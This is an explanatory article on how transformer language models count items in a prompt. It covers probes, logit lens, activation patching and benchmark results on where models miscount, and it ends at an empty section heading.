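# How language models count the items in a text, and why a correct internal count can produce a wrong answer

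## What counting requires of a transformer and how its activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. In research on these models, counting means giving the number of items of some kind in the prompt, such as cats in a story, words in a list, copies of one word, or letters inside a word. The task needs no outside knowledge and every item is in the prompt, yet models often get it wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output by the computations inside it, study why. Their experiments need access to the numbers a model computes between input and output, so they mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

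### From a prompt to a digit

The passage "A cat slept on the wall. A dog barked at a cat. Another dog chased a cat." contains three cats and two dogs. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked several models "How many cats are in the passage?" and told them to answer with just the number. Dogs and other animals served as distractors, which are similar things that the model should not count.

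The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works on. A short common word such as "cat" is usually one token. Rarer words are split into several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the vector has 4,096 entries.

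From there on the network holds one vector per token position and changes it layer by layer, through 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at one position as

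h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) the attention output and f(l) the feed-forward output. Any such intermediate vector is an activation. The running sum at a position is its residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because the layers only add, whatever one of them writes stays until a later one writes something that cancels it. A number from an early layer can still be there at the end, alongside anything later layers have put in.

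Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two more matrices to get a key and a value for each. The match between query and key sets the weight that position i gives to position j:

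A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and a final matrix converts the sum into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The weights therefore determine how much the value at each position contributes. At the end of the cat prompt, for example, a head might put most of its weight on the three "cat" tokens and add mostly information from their values to the residual stream.

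Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. When the question follows the passage, the vectors at the three cats are therefore the same whatever the question asks. Any tally within the passage has to form before the question, and the model can select cats rather than dogs only afterwards. If the question comes before the passage, the vectors in the passage can depend on it.

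The feed-forward layer multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It treats every position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains, so it can transform a number already present at a position but cannot read items at other positions.

The output layer, which follows the last transformer layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 rows in Qwen3-8B. The final vector is first rescaled, a step called normalisation, and a token's score (its logit) is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector. The score depends on the row's length and on how closely the row and the vector point in the same direction. The digit rows are the rows for the digit tokens. A softmax converts all the scores into probabilities.

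The network makes a prediction at every position, but the first token of the reply comes only from the prediction at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position. In a chat model, this last prompt token is usually part of the markers that open the assistant's turn. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies "Total:" as the start of the answer and studies the last token of that text. To produce each further token of the reply, the software appends the previous one to the text and runs the network again. Some models have a single token for "12", while others need one run for the "1" and another for the "2".

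### Four jobs

To answer "3" to the cat prompt, the network has to recognise the relevant items (the cats but not the dogs), keep or compute their number, and move that number to the answer position. There it has to express the number as a digit token, which means the final vector must give the row for "3" a higher score than every other row.

A transformer need not do these jobs in separate components, or in this order. The activations at each cat might carry a running count of the relevant items. The three cats would then carry 1, 2 and 3, and attention could retrieve the total from the last one. Or the activations at each cat might only mark it as relevant, and the model would first compute the number at the answer position, when attention gathers all the marks at once.

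A wrong answer alone rarely shows which job failed. An answer of 5 suggests that the network counted the dogs as well. An answer of 2 is more ambiguous. The network may have missed a cat, or recognised all three and lost one on the way to the answer position. Or the right number may have reached that position, but the row for "2" still got the highest score.

### Four tasks and two ways of answering

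The cat question is an example of entity counting, where a passage mentions several kinds of thing and the model must count only one kind. Shan and colleagues use a long-distance version, in which the model must say how many short records are scattered through thousands of tokens of unrelated prose.

In list-length counting, every item matters, so the model doesn't have to filter any out. It still has to work out where one item ends and the next begins, because a rare word or a random string can take several tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) give models a bracketed list of words separated by spaces and ask how many items it contains.

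In repeated-token counting, all the items are identical. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asks how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten "apple" tokens, which differ only in position. In one variant, "banana" replaces one of the apples, so the model must do a little of the filtering that entity counting requires.

Character counting, such as the stock example of counting the r's in "strawberry", differs from all of these because the letters are not separate units in the input. A token covers several letters, so the network can count the r's only if training has given it some information about how the token is spelled. Ait Hou and colleagues distinguish list-length counting from this task and from sums such as 37+86, where the prompt states the quantities.

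The same question can also require very different amounts of computation, depending on how the model answers. In direct answering, the model gives the number immediately, so for a one-token answer it must do all four jobs in a single pass through the layers. In enumeration, the model first writes the items out one by one. Each written item is added to the input for the next pass and has its own position and residual stream, so the network can process one item at a time and record its progress in the text. Reasoning models often do this unprompted in the trace they write before replying. Researchers can also get an ordinary chat model to do it by asking for the list first and then the total.

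### Reading activations without changing them

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into observational ones, which read the internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. The two main observational techniques in work on counting are the linear probe and the logit lens.

A linear probe answers the question of whether a simple formula can recover the count from the activations. The researcher runs many prompts with known counts through the model, saves the vector h at one layer and position for each, and fits

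ĉ = w · h + b

where ĉ is the predicted count, w a vector of weights and b a constant. The language model itself does not change. For one of these probes Garcia used 800 training prompts with counts from 1 to 9. With 4,096 weights to adjust, ordinary least squares can match 800 training counts perfectly and still do badly on new prompts. Ridge regression guards against this by choosing the w and b that minimise

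Σ (c − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here c is the true count, and the penalty λ discourages large weights. The researcher then scores the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it.

What a probe's score shows depends on where its input vector comes from. Garcia fits some probes to the average of the activations at all mentions of the counted animal, and others to the activations at the answer position. The researcher computes the average, and no single position in the network holds it. A good score on the average therefore shows that the mentions together contain the count, but not whether the count has reached the place where the answer forms.

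Two figures describe how good a probe is. R² is the share of the variance in the true counts that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

with c̄ the average true count. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average, and it falls below 0 for anything worse than that. Rounding accuracy is the share of predictions that equal the true count after rounding to the nearest integer. The two can come apart badly. Suppose a probe overshoots by 0.6 on every count from 1 to 9. Its R² is about 0.95, and its rounding accuracy is zero. Stretch the range to 1–20 with the same error and R² climbs to 0.99, with every rounded answer still wrong.

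The probe is linear because a sufficiently powerful probe could do much of the counting itself from raw traces of the items. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which the model's next layer could also compute but may not. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats the gap between the information a probe finds and the information the model uses as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

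The logit lens needs no fitting. It takes an activation from an intermediate layer, applies the model's own final normalisation and output layer, and shows which token would come out if the network stopped there:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where W is the output matrix. For counting, Garcia looks only at the scores of the number tokens from 1 to 20 and checks whether the highest one matches the true count. Venkatesh applies the lens before and after each half of a layer, to see whether attention or the feed-forward block changed the leading digit. The lens has a weakness in early layers, whose activations may not yet be in a form the output layer can interpret, so Rai and colleagues advise caution and class its results as correlational. A digit that leads halfway through may also lose its place later.

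The probe and the output layer can give different counts from the same vector, and most of the recent work on counting tries to explain why. For example, a probe at the answer position gives 3, the correct count, while the model prints "2". The probe's weights are fitted to predict the count, whereas the output layer uses the rows it learned in training. The count may lie along a direction that has little effect on the scores the digit rows produce. A late layer may add a stronger push towards another digit. Or the probe may be picking up something that merely correlates with the count, such as the length of the prompt, which grows with every added item unless the researcher controls for it. Observation alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

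### Changing activations to test what the answer depends on

Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. A zero there may never have occurred in training, and that alone can make the answer wrong. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts. This is gentler, but the average can also be unnatural. Rai and colleagues point out that if the outputs lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real output lies. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's output from another real prompt. As a control, Shan and colleagues also ablate randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which shows how much damage ablation does in general.

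Activation patching locates where a network carries the difference between two prompts that differ in one respect. In the cat example, the second passage could end "Another cat chased a cat", which makes four cats and one dog without shifting any token's position. The researcher runs the four-cat prompt and saves its activations, then runs the three-cat prompt and overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the answer changes from 3 to 4, the patched activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this over many layers and positions traces the difference's path to the answer.

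Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose two heads each bring the full total to the answer position, and either is enough for a correct answer. Corrupting one head then changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run repairs the answer. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

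Some patches also have a guaranteed result, so they can't show how the count reached the patched position. For example, replacing the whole vector at the answer position after the last layer always transfers the first token of the answer, because the output layer receives nothing else.

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations controls the answer. The researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes as

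h̃ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. The vector often comes from a contrast between two sets of prompts, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes. For a count it could be the average activation on four-cat prompts minus the average on three-cat prompts. It could also be the weight vector w of a probe, which makes steering a direct test of whether the direction that predicts the count also moves it. Adding v should then raise the answer and subtracting it should lower the answer.

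A failure to steer is harder to interpret than a success, because the layer may be wrong, α may be too small, or α may be so large that it pushes the activations outside the range the network normally produces. A success also needs checking, since steering that corrects some counts may spoil others. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore also measure how steering affects lists the model had already counted correctly.

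## Which counts models get right and which they get wrong

Shan and colleagues measured how counting accuracy changes with the number of items, the length of the passage and the way the model answers. They scattered one-sentence records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86," through essays by the investor Paul Graham. Each passage contained 1 to 20 records and ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Twelve groups of open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered each passage both directly and after written reasoning. Most groups were a single model whose reasoning could be turned on or off, but two paired a chat model with a separate reasoning model. An answer counted as right only if the total was exactly correct. With 30 passages for each combination of count and length, the benchmark produced 80,640 answers.

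### Large counts and long passages

When the models answered directly, their median accuracy on 1,000-token passages was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, so a large count is enough to cause failure even in a short document. Longer passages lowered accuracy further in some models but had little effect in others. With five records, the direct accuracy of Ministral 3 8B fell from 73% at 1,000 tokens to 17% at 20,000, while that of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

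Averaged over all counts and lengths, direct accuracy ranged from 18% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to 55% for Gemma-4-31B. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. Qwen3-14B averaged 36%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 45%. Written reasoning made a much larger difference than size, adding 28 to 63 percentage points depending on the group. Qwen3-4B averaged 94% with reasoning, while Qwen3-32B, which is eight times larger, averaged 48% without it.

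Reasoning helps less when the count is large and the passage is long, and the weaker models lose accuracy even at moderate counts. With five records to count, Gemma-4-E4B with reasoning was always right on 1,000-token passages but only 43% of the time on 20,000-token passages. Shan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. Including those longer passages lowered average accuracy with reasoning from 98% to 73% for Qwen3-32B and from 99% to 88% for Gemma-4-31B.

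Some of these failures have little to do with counting. When a text of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly and only 14 times after reasoning. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the trace reached the 4,096-token limit, usually because the model kept repeating phrases. Qwen3-32B's original context length is 32,768 tokens, and the researchers had switched off YaRN, a method for extending it, in these runs. The result may therefore reflect the use of the model beyond its normal context length more than its ability to count.

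Shan and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracy after reasoning. It treats a count of N as N steps that all have to succeed:

p = (1 − α)(1 − γ)^N

Here p is the accuracy, γ is the chance that any one step fails at a given passage length, and α is a chance of failure that does not depend on the count. Ignoring α, a γ of 1% gives 97% accuracy for three records and 82% for twenty. If a longer passage raises γ to 5%, accuracy drops to 86% for three records and 36% for twenty, which is why accuracy falls so sharply when a long passage contains many records. The formula predicted the median accuracy at counts left out of the fit with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. However, it assumes that steps fail independently. Also, γ is estimated from final answers, so it covers every kind of failure, including traces that hit the token limit, and is not a measured rate of missed records.

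For direct answers they tried a different formula, in which the model has a noisy estimate of the total and the noise grows in proportion to the count:

p = 2Φ(1 / (2sN)) − 1

where s is the standard deviation of the noise at a count of one and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer is right when the estimate lies within half a unit of N. This formula did worse, with a typical error of 15.2 points. The medians at 1,000 tokens suggest why. If s is set to give 30% at ten records, the formula predicts 80% at three and 15% at twenty, but the models scored 100% and 0%. Real accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster than proportional noise would make it fall.

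Accuracy does not always fall smoothly as passages get longer. When answering directly, Gemma-4-31B correctly counted the records in none of 30 twenty-record passages at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and none of 30 at 15,000. Shan and colleagues did not identify the cause. The model may tend to answer "20" at certain lengths. If so, the 21 correct answers would be little evidence of its ability to count.

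### Different models make different mistakes

Such habits are easier to see when several models count the same lists. Ait Hou and colleagues gave 1,300 prompts, each with a list of 3 to 15 items, to seven open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 13 lengths, they generated 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words in mixed scripts, and random strings of consonants and digits. The question was always worded the same way and asked for only a single integer.

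In the results table, the even–odd gap is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points, across all five kinds of list. The last column covers only common words.

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even–odd gap | Share of wrong answers that are too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 | 11% |
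| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | +39 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 | 94% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 | 95% |

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It tended to answer odd counts with a neighbouring even number, such as 12 for eleven items and 14 for fifteen. Gemma 2 27B and two other Qwen-based models showed a similar gap in accuracy between even and odd counts. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed no reliable gap. When it was wrong, it usually answered with one of a few mid-sized numbers, mainly 11, 8 and 9. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low.

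These patterns are hard to explain by attention having to spread over more items. That should make every model steadily worse as lists grow, and it doesn't explain why a model would fail at eleven items and recover at twelve.

Models in the same family do not always share a pattern either. Llama 3.1 8B undercounts like the larger Llama, but Gemma 2 9B has a gap of −30 points where Gemma 2 27B has +24. Gemma 2 9B gives one fixed number for longer lists, so it scores well by accident when that number is the true length. Judged by accuracy alone, it would seem to be good at certain odd counts.

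Part of the pattern exists before a model learns to follow instructions. The base version of Qwen 2.5 32B had a 47-point even–odd gap on common words, which instruction tuning widened to 77 points. OLMo changed more. Its base version's wrong answers tended to be small numbers such as 5, 6 and 4, and the preference for mid-sized numbers grew during later stages of training. To look for an explanation, Ait Hou and colleagues measured how often each number occurs in a sample of 50,000 of OLMo's training documents. Frequency correlated with accuracy over all lengths (r = 0.66), but the correlation disappeared from eight items upwards (r = −0.12). Nobody has yet found what in the training causes these preferences.

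Rewording the question made little difference to Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy gap between even and odd lengths. On common words, the gap was 80 to 92 points across three alternative phrasings, and it was 90 points when the question was how many arguments the model would pass to a software tool. But when the items appeared in a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, accuracy on even lengths fell to 13%. The odd-to-even error is therefore not limited to one prompt, but it doesn't fully describe how the model counts items in prose.

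### What tokenization can and cannot explain

All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings use about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against tokenization as a common explanation for miscounting. Under that explanation, a model might lose track of where items begin and end when the tokenizer breaks them into several pieces, or it might count pieces instead of items.

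This rules out the simple explanation that more tokens make a list harder to count. The input may still affect accuracy, because random strings also look more different from one another than everyday nouns do, and that may help a model keep them apart. Ait Hou and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Qwen 2.5 32B severely undercounted their mixed-script lists, which also shows that the items' appearance matters.

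One test of the idea that models count pieces used items made of several words. For even counts, Qwen 2.5 32B's answer matched the number of items in about 65 to 78% of cases and the number of separate words in at most 12.5%. For odd counts, the earlier error recurred: with eleven items, the model answered 12 in 85% of cases. The model evidently distinguishes items from words to some extent, and the error has another cause.

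Counting letters inside a word differs from counting items in a list because one token can contain several letters. In a list of words separated by spaces, each item has at least one token of its own, even if the tokenizer splits it into several. If the tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model must have learned that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two, and then add them up. Writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" usually gives each letter its own token, which makes the task much closer to counting list items. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to list lengths and do not reject tokenization as a cause of errors in other tasks.

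### Writing the list out first

Ait Hou and colleagues also told three of the models to enumerate the items before giving the total. On lists of 10 to 15 items, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B rose to between 98% and 100% for both odd and even lengths. OLMo 2 32B, the least accurate of the seven models at direct answering, reached 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. They tested each model on 120 prompts.

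The weights and the items were the same as before, so these models can tell the items apart and count them correctly one at a time, but they have trouble giving the total at once. Training on reasoning traces is not enough to fix this. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, still had a 39-point gap under the standard question. The researchers did not test the enumeration instruction on that model.

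### How far frontier models can count

All the figures so far come from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. The drop to 0% at twenty records was measured in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters answering directly, so it does not show a limit on AI in general. The most extensive data on larger commercial models come from Stable Counting Capacity, a test that Dai and Fan introduced in May 2026 in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*.

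The test is a form of repeated-token counting. A model sees a run of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a", and must reply with only their number, without using tools. In the original procedure, Dai and Fan drew 16 random counts within 20% of a target length, which started at 32. If the average error stayed below 5% of the target, they moved to longer sequences. After a failure, they narrowed down the boundary between passing and failing lengths.

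Dai and Fan (2026) replaced this procedure in *Language models fail at extended rule following*, the revised version of the paper. They now ask about each length once, from 1 upwards (some scans skip lengths), and accept only the exact number. The counting capacity is the point that best divides the results into a lower part, where the model is right more than half the time, and an upper part, where it is right less than half the time. This point is usually not the first mistake, since in 284 of 296 measurements the model gave correct answers beyond its first wrong one.

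Under the old rule, Claude Opus 4 had a capacity of 2,176, nearly three times Claude Opus 4.6's 768. Under the new rule, Opus 4 scores 580 without reasoning and Opus 4.6 scores 618. At a length of 2,176, a 5% tolerance allows an average error of 109, so the old figure reflected good estimation as well as exact counting.

The latest catalogue covers 205 models, and their median capacity is 50. The table shows some of the models that Dai and Fan measured with reasoning both off and on.

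| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Among the models with only one setting in the catalogue, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 518, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 352, Claude Fable 5 scored 317 and Grok 4.6 scored 226. Small differences mean little because repeated scans of the same model vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored from 320 to 424.

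Newer models are not consistently better. Median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median advertised context window grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. Capacity can also fall sharply within a product line, as it did from Claude Opus 4.6 (618) to Opus 4.7 (158). Because capacity can change this much between neighbouring releases, these figures are a poor guide to models released after the scans.

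Reasoning helped a lot with scattered records but barely helps here. In 77 models where Dai and Fan could confirm that the reasoning switch worked, the median change in capacity was zero, and half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 items. This is probably because a model can write down "Seoul" and then look for the next city, but nothing it writes can distinguish the 47th "a" from the 48th. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 247 of them, the model counted a list it was generating itself, which stopped at a round number, ran past the true end or differed from the prompt. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that it still had to count the actual string. In 434 traces, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning.

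The capacity limit is also less abrupt than the first version of the paper claimed. In repeated scans, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, about a tenth of the capacity. Beyond that, wrong answers are often round numbers or are off by a round amount, such as ten or a hundred. Of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The same error appeared when the model had to write the number in words, so it does not come from writing out digits. When asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases at lengths up to 479. It had lost a hundred but kept the units. Because the model reasons before answering, the error may have happened in its written trace.

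Dai and Fan have narrowed both their method and their conclusions. In the first version of their paper, they inferred from the counting failures that all the models lack general logical competence and cannot reliably follow even simple rules. The latest version adds control tasks in which every step involves a different word. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links from word to word, although its counting capacity with reasoning is 89. Dai and Fan now say the limit applies only to running values that a model cannot tie to a particular place in the text.

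Even for identical symbols, the capacity depends on how the list looks. Dai and Fan tried eleven combinations of symbol and separator on 16 commercially served models and six that they ran locally. Replacing the comma with a space lowered the capacity of 15 of the commercial models and all six local ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity fell from 370 to 141, and it was 42 with the section sign (§) as separator. The number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within the commercial models. In the local models, a space halved the tokens per item and still made counting worse, which fits the finding that random strings are easier to count than common words.

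The separator may also help explain why the studies' results don't match. Gemma 2 27B has a capacity of 21 on "a, a, a", yet it got only 38% of Ait Hou and colleagues' common-word lists right, none of which had more than 15 items. Those lists used spaces without commas, but they also used different words instead of one repeated letter, and no experiment has varied the separator and the items separately. The distance between items could also matter. Qwen3-8B can count about 25 letters in a row without reasoning, but when Shan and colleagues spread ten records over 10,000 tokens, it got none of ten test passages right.

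## How accurately a linear probe reads the count

When a model outputs 12 as the length of an eleven-word list, its activations may still encode the correct count. Linear probes test for this, and on all four counting tasks they recover the true count more often than the models output it. The strength of this evidence depends on how exact the probes' predictions are and on what else in the prompts changed along with the count.

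### Scores on the four tasks

For entity counting, Garcia generated 4,320 passages that mentioned the target animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times, with 720 for each count. The passages also differed in length, number of distractors and spacing of the mentions. A ridge probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the count from the average of the activations at all the mentions. Its R² was 0.977 at layer 0, peaked at 0.997 at layer 3 and was still 0.992 at layer 35, the last layer.

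At the answer position, a probe on layer 2 reached an R² of 0.993 for counts from 1 to 9. Its predictions were off by 0.18 on average, and 96.0% of them rounded to the right number. In a test on 600 prompts, 98.7% of the rounded predictions were correct overall, and at least 96.8% were correct for each count. On the same prompts, Qwen3-8B's highest-scoring digit token was correct only 13.7% of the time. The probe's accuracy varies with the prompt, and was 79% in one run with Qwen's chat template.

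Garcia also found R² values above 0.99 in Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and Pythia-410M, a small research model. The best layer was the third of 24 in Pythia but the thirtieth of 32 in Mistral, so the depth at which the count is most readable varies between models.

For repeated-token counting, Venkatesh used far fewer prompts. Each of five models was given 13 lists, with 3 to 15 copies of a word, and a ridge probe predicted the number of copies from the activations at the last prompt token. Venkatesh used leave-one-out evaluation, fitting the probe on twelve lists, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for every list. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from layer 1 onward. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and fell to 0.93 at the last. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was roughly 0.70 to 0.90 in the first eight layers and reached 0.96 to 0.99 in layers 22 to 26.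 All three models give a wrong answer for ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which answer correctly, had peak R² values of 0.995 and 0.985.

Before the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, R² was −0.17, the score of a probe with no information. The last token is the same in all 13 prompts, so the probe can only predict the average of the other twelve counts, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17. The information about the count must therefore reach the last position through the layers, and most of it arrives in the first layer.

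For list-length counting, Ait Hou and colleagues fitted probes at the answer position in their seven models, using 40 lists of common words for each length from 3 to 15. At the last layer, the probes' rounding accuracy was 92% to 98%. The models themselves gave the correct count for 30% to 89% of these 520 lists.

Character counting gives the least consistent results. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, whose answers were right about as often as random guesses among 1, 2 and 3. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet, on up to 1,000 words for each possible count. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of all the models. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for the letters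 within a single token, somewhat lower for the whole word at its last token, and below 80% at the end of the prompt. Some of the information about the letters is evidently lost between the word and the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

Garcia reports a much higher figure, 96.8%, for letter counts at the answer position of Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different models and different probes. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which scores each possible count separately and picks the highest. A classifier treats 2 and 3 as unrelated categories, whereas ridge regression uses their order. In a robustness check on entity counting, a classifier on layer 2 of Qwen3-8B was right only 47.8% of the time, although ridge regression does very well at that layer. A low score can therefore reflect the choice of probe as well as the contents of the activations.

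### What a high R² means for exact counts

A high R² does not guarantee exact predictions, but with some assumptions it gives an estimate of the rounding accuracy, the share of errors smaller than half a unit. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same spread at every count, then

σ = √[(1 − R²) · Var(c)]

rounding accuracy ≈ 2Φ(0.5 / σ) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, Var(c) is the variance of the true counts and Φ is the normal distribution function, as before.

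A probe can have a high R² and still get most counts wrong. Suppose the counts run from 1 to 10 and are equally common, so their variance is 8.25. With an R² of 0.91, the typical error is √(0.09 × 8.25), or about 0.86, and only about 44% of the predictions round to the right number. Getting 95% right requires an R² of about 0.992, or about 0.9999 if the counts run from 1 to 100.

Several published results include both figures, so we can use them to check the formula. For the list-length row, R² is the square of the reported correlation between predicted and true counts, 0.997.

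| Probe | Range | R² | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, entities, layer 2 | 1–9 | 0.993 | 98% | 96% |
| Garcia, entities, layer 0 | 1–9 | 0.960 | 67% | 66% |
| Garcia, entities, layer 0 | 10–20 | 0.990 | 89% | 90% |
| Garcia, largest number in a passage | 1–9 | 0.757 | 31% | 40% |
| Ait Hou and colleagues, list length, Qwen 2.5 32B | 3–15 | 0.994 | 92% | 92% |

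In the two layer-0 rows, the measured figure is the share of answers that were correct when Garcia used the probe's prediction to choose the model's answer, a method close to rounding the prediction. The fourth row is for finding the largest number in a passage, not counting, but it shows that a probe can have an R² of 0.757 and still find the right number in only 40% of 90 test passages.

Some of the scores look less uniform when converted to rounding accuracy. Garcia describes the encoding of counts in Qwen3-8B as near-perfect in all 36 layers. For the six counts in that experiment, which have a variance of about 14.5, the formula gives a rounding accuracy of 61% at layer 0, 98% at layer 3 and 86% at layer 35.

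The range of counts also affects the published scores. At layer 3, the R² was 0.949 on the prompts Garcia calls easy and 0.997 on all prompts. If "easy" means counts from 1 to 3, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the typical error was about 0.18 on the easy prompts and 0.21 on all of them. In that case, the probe was no less accurate on small counts, and its R² was lower only because those counts vary less.

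Venkatesh does not report how often the probe's predictions round to the correct count. If the errors are normally distributed, which 13 predictions per layer are too few to confirm, an R² of 0.997 for counts from 3 to 15 corresponds to roughly 98% of predictions rounding correctly, 0.95 to 45%, and 0.93 to 39%. The last-layer R² values for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, 0.86 and 0.84, correspond to only 28% and 26%. Yet these are the two models that count well. Their output layers produce the right number from the same last-layer vectors from which the probe recovers only a rough estimate.

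The design of the test may explain why R² falls at the last layer. Because each count has only one prompt, the probe is always tested on a count it wasn't trained on. It can still predict that count if the counts lie in order along a line. Near the output, however, the model has to produce different tokens for different numbers, and the vector for 9 may no longer lie between those for 8 and 10. R² could then fall because the number is represented in a different form, even if no information has been lost.

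### Averaging can do part of the counting

The probes with the highest R² in Garcia's layer-by-layer results receive an average over all mentions of the animal. Even if each mention carries only its own place in the sequence, the average can reveal the total. Suppose that the activation at the i-th cat is

h(i) = a + i · u

where a is the same for every cat and u is the direction along which the running index grows. The average over n cats is then

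h̄ = a + [(n + 1) / 2] · u

The average index is 2 for three cats and 3 for five, so a linear probe can get the total by doubling the average and subtracting one. The vector at the last cat encodes n, but nothing in it marks n as the total, because the vector cannot depend on whether another cat comes later.

The average over all mentions can help predict the total even when no mention encodes a count. Suppose a feature for "new in this text" has the value 1 at the first cat and 0 at every later cat. Its average over n cats is 1/n. For the six counts that Garcia used, a linear probe could predict the total from this average with an R² of about 0.61, although the feature has the same value at the second cat as at the twelfth.

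The researcher also chooses which tokens to average, keeping those that refer to cats and leaving out the dogs, so the probe does not show whether the model could make the same selection. Attention computes weighted averages too and might combine the mentions in a similar way, but the probe's success doesn't show that it does.

None of this affects the probes at the answer position. Their R² of 0.993 is stronger evidence than the R² of 0.997 obtained for the average of the mentions.

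### Count or length?

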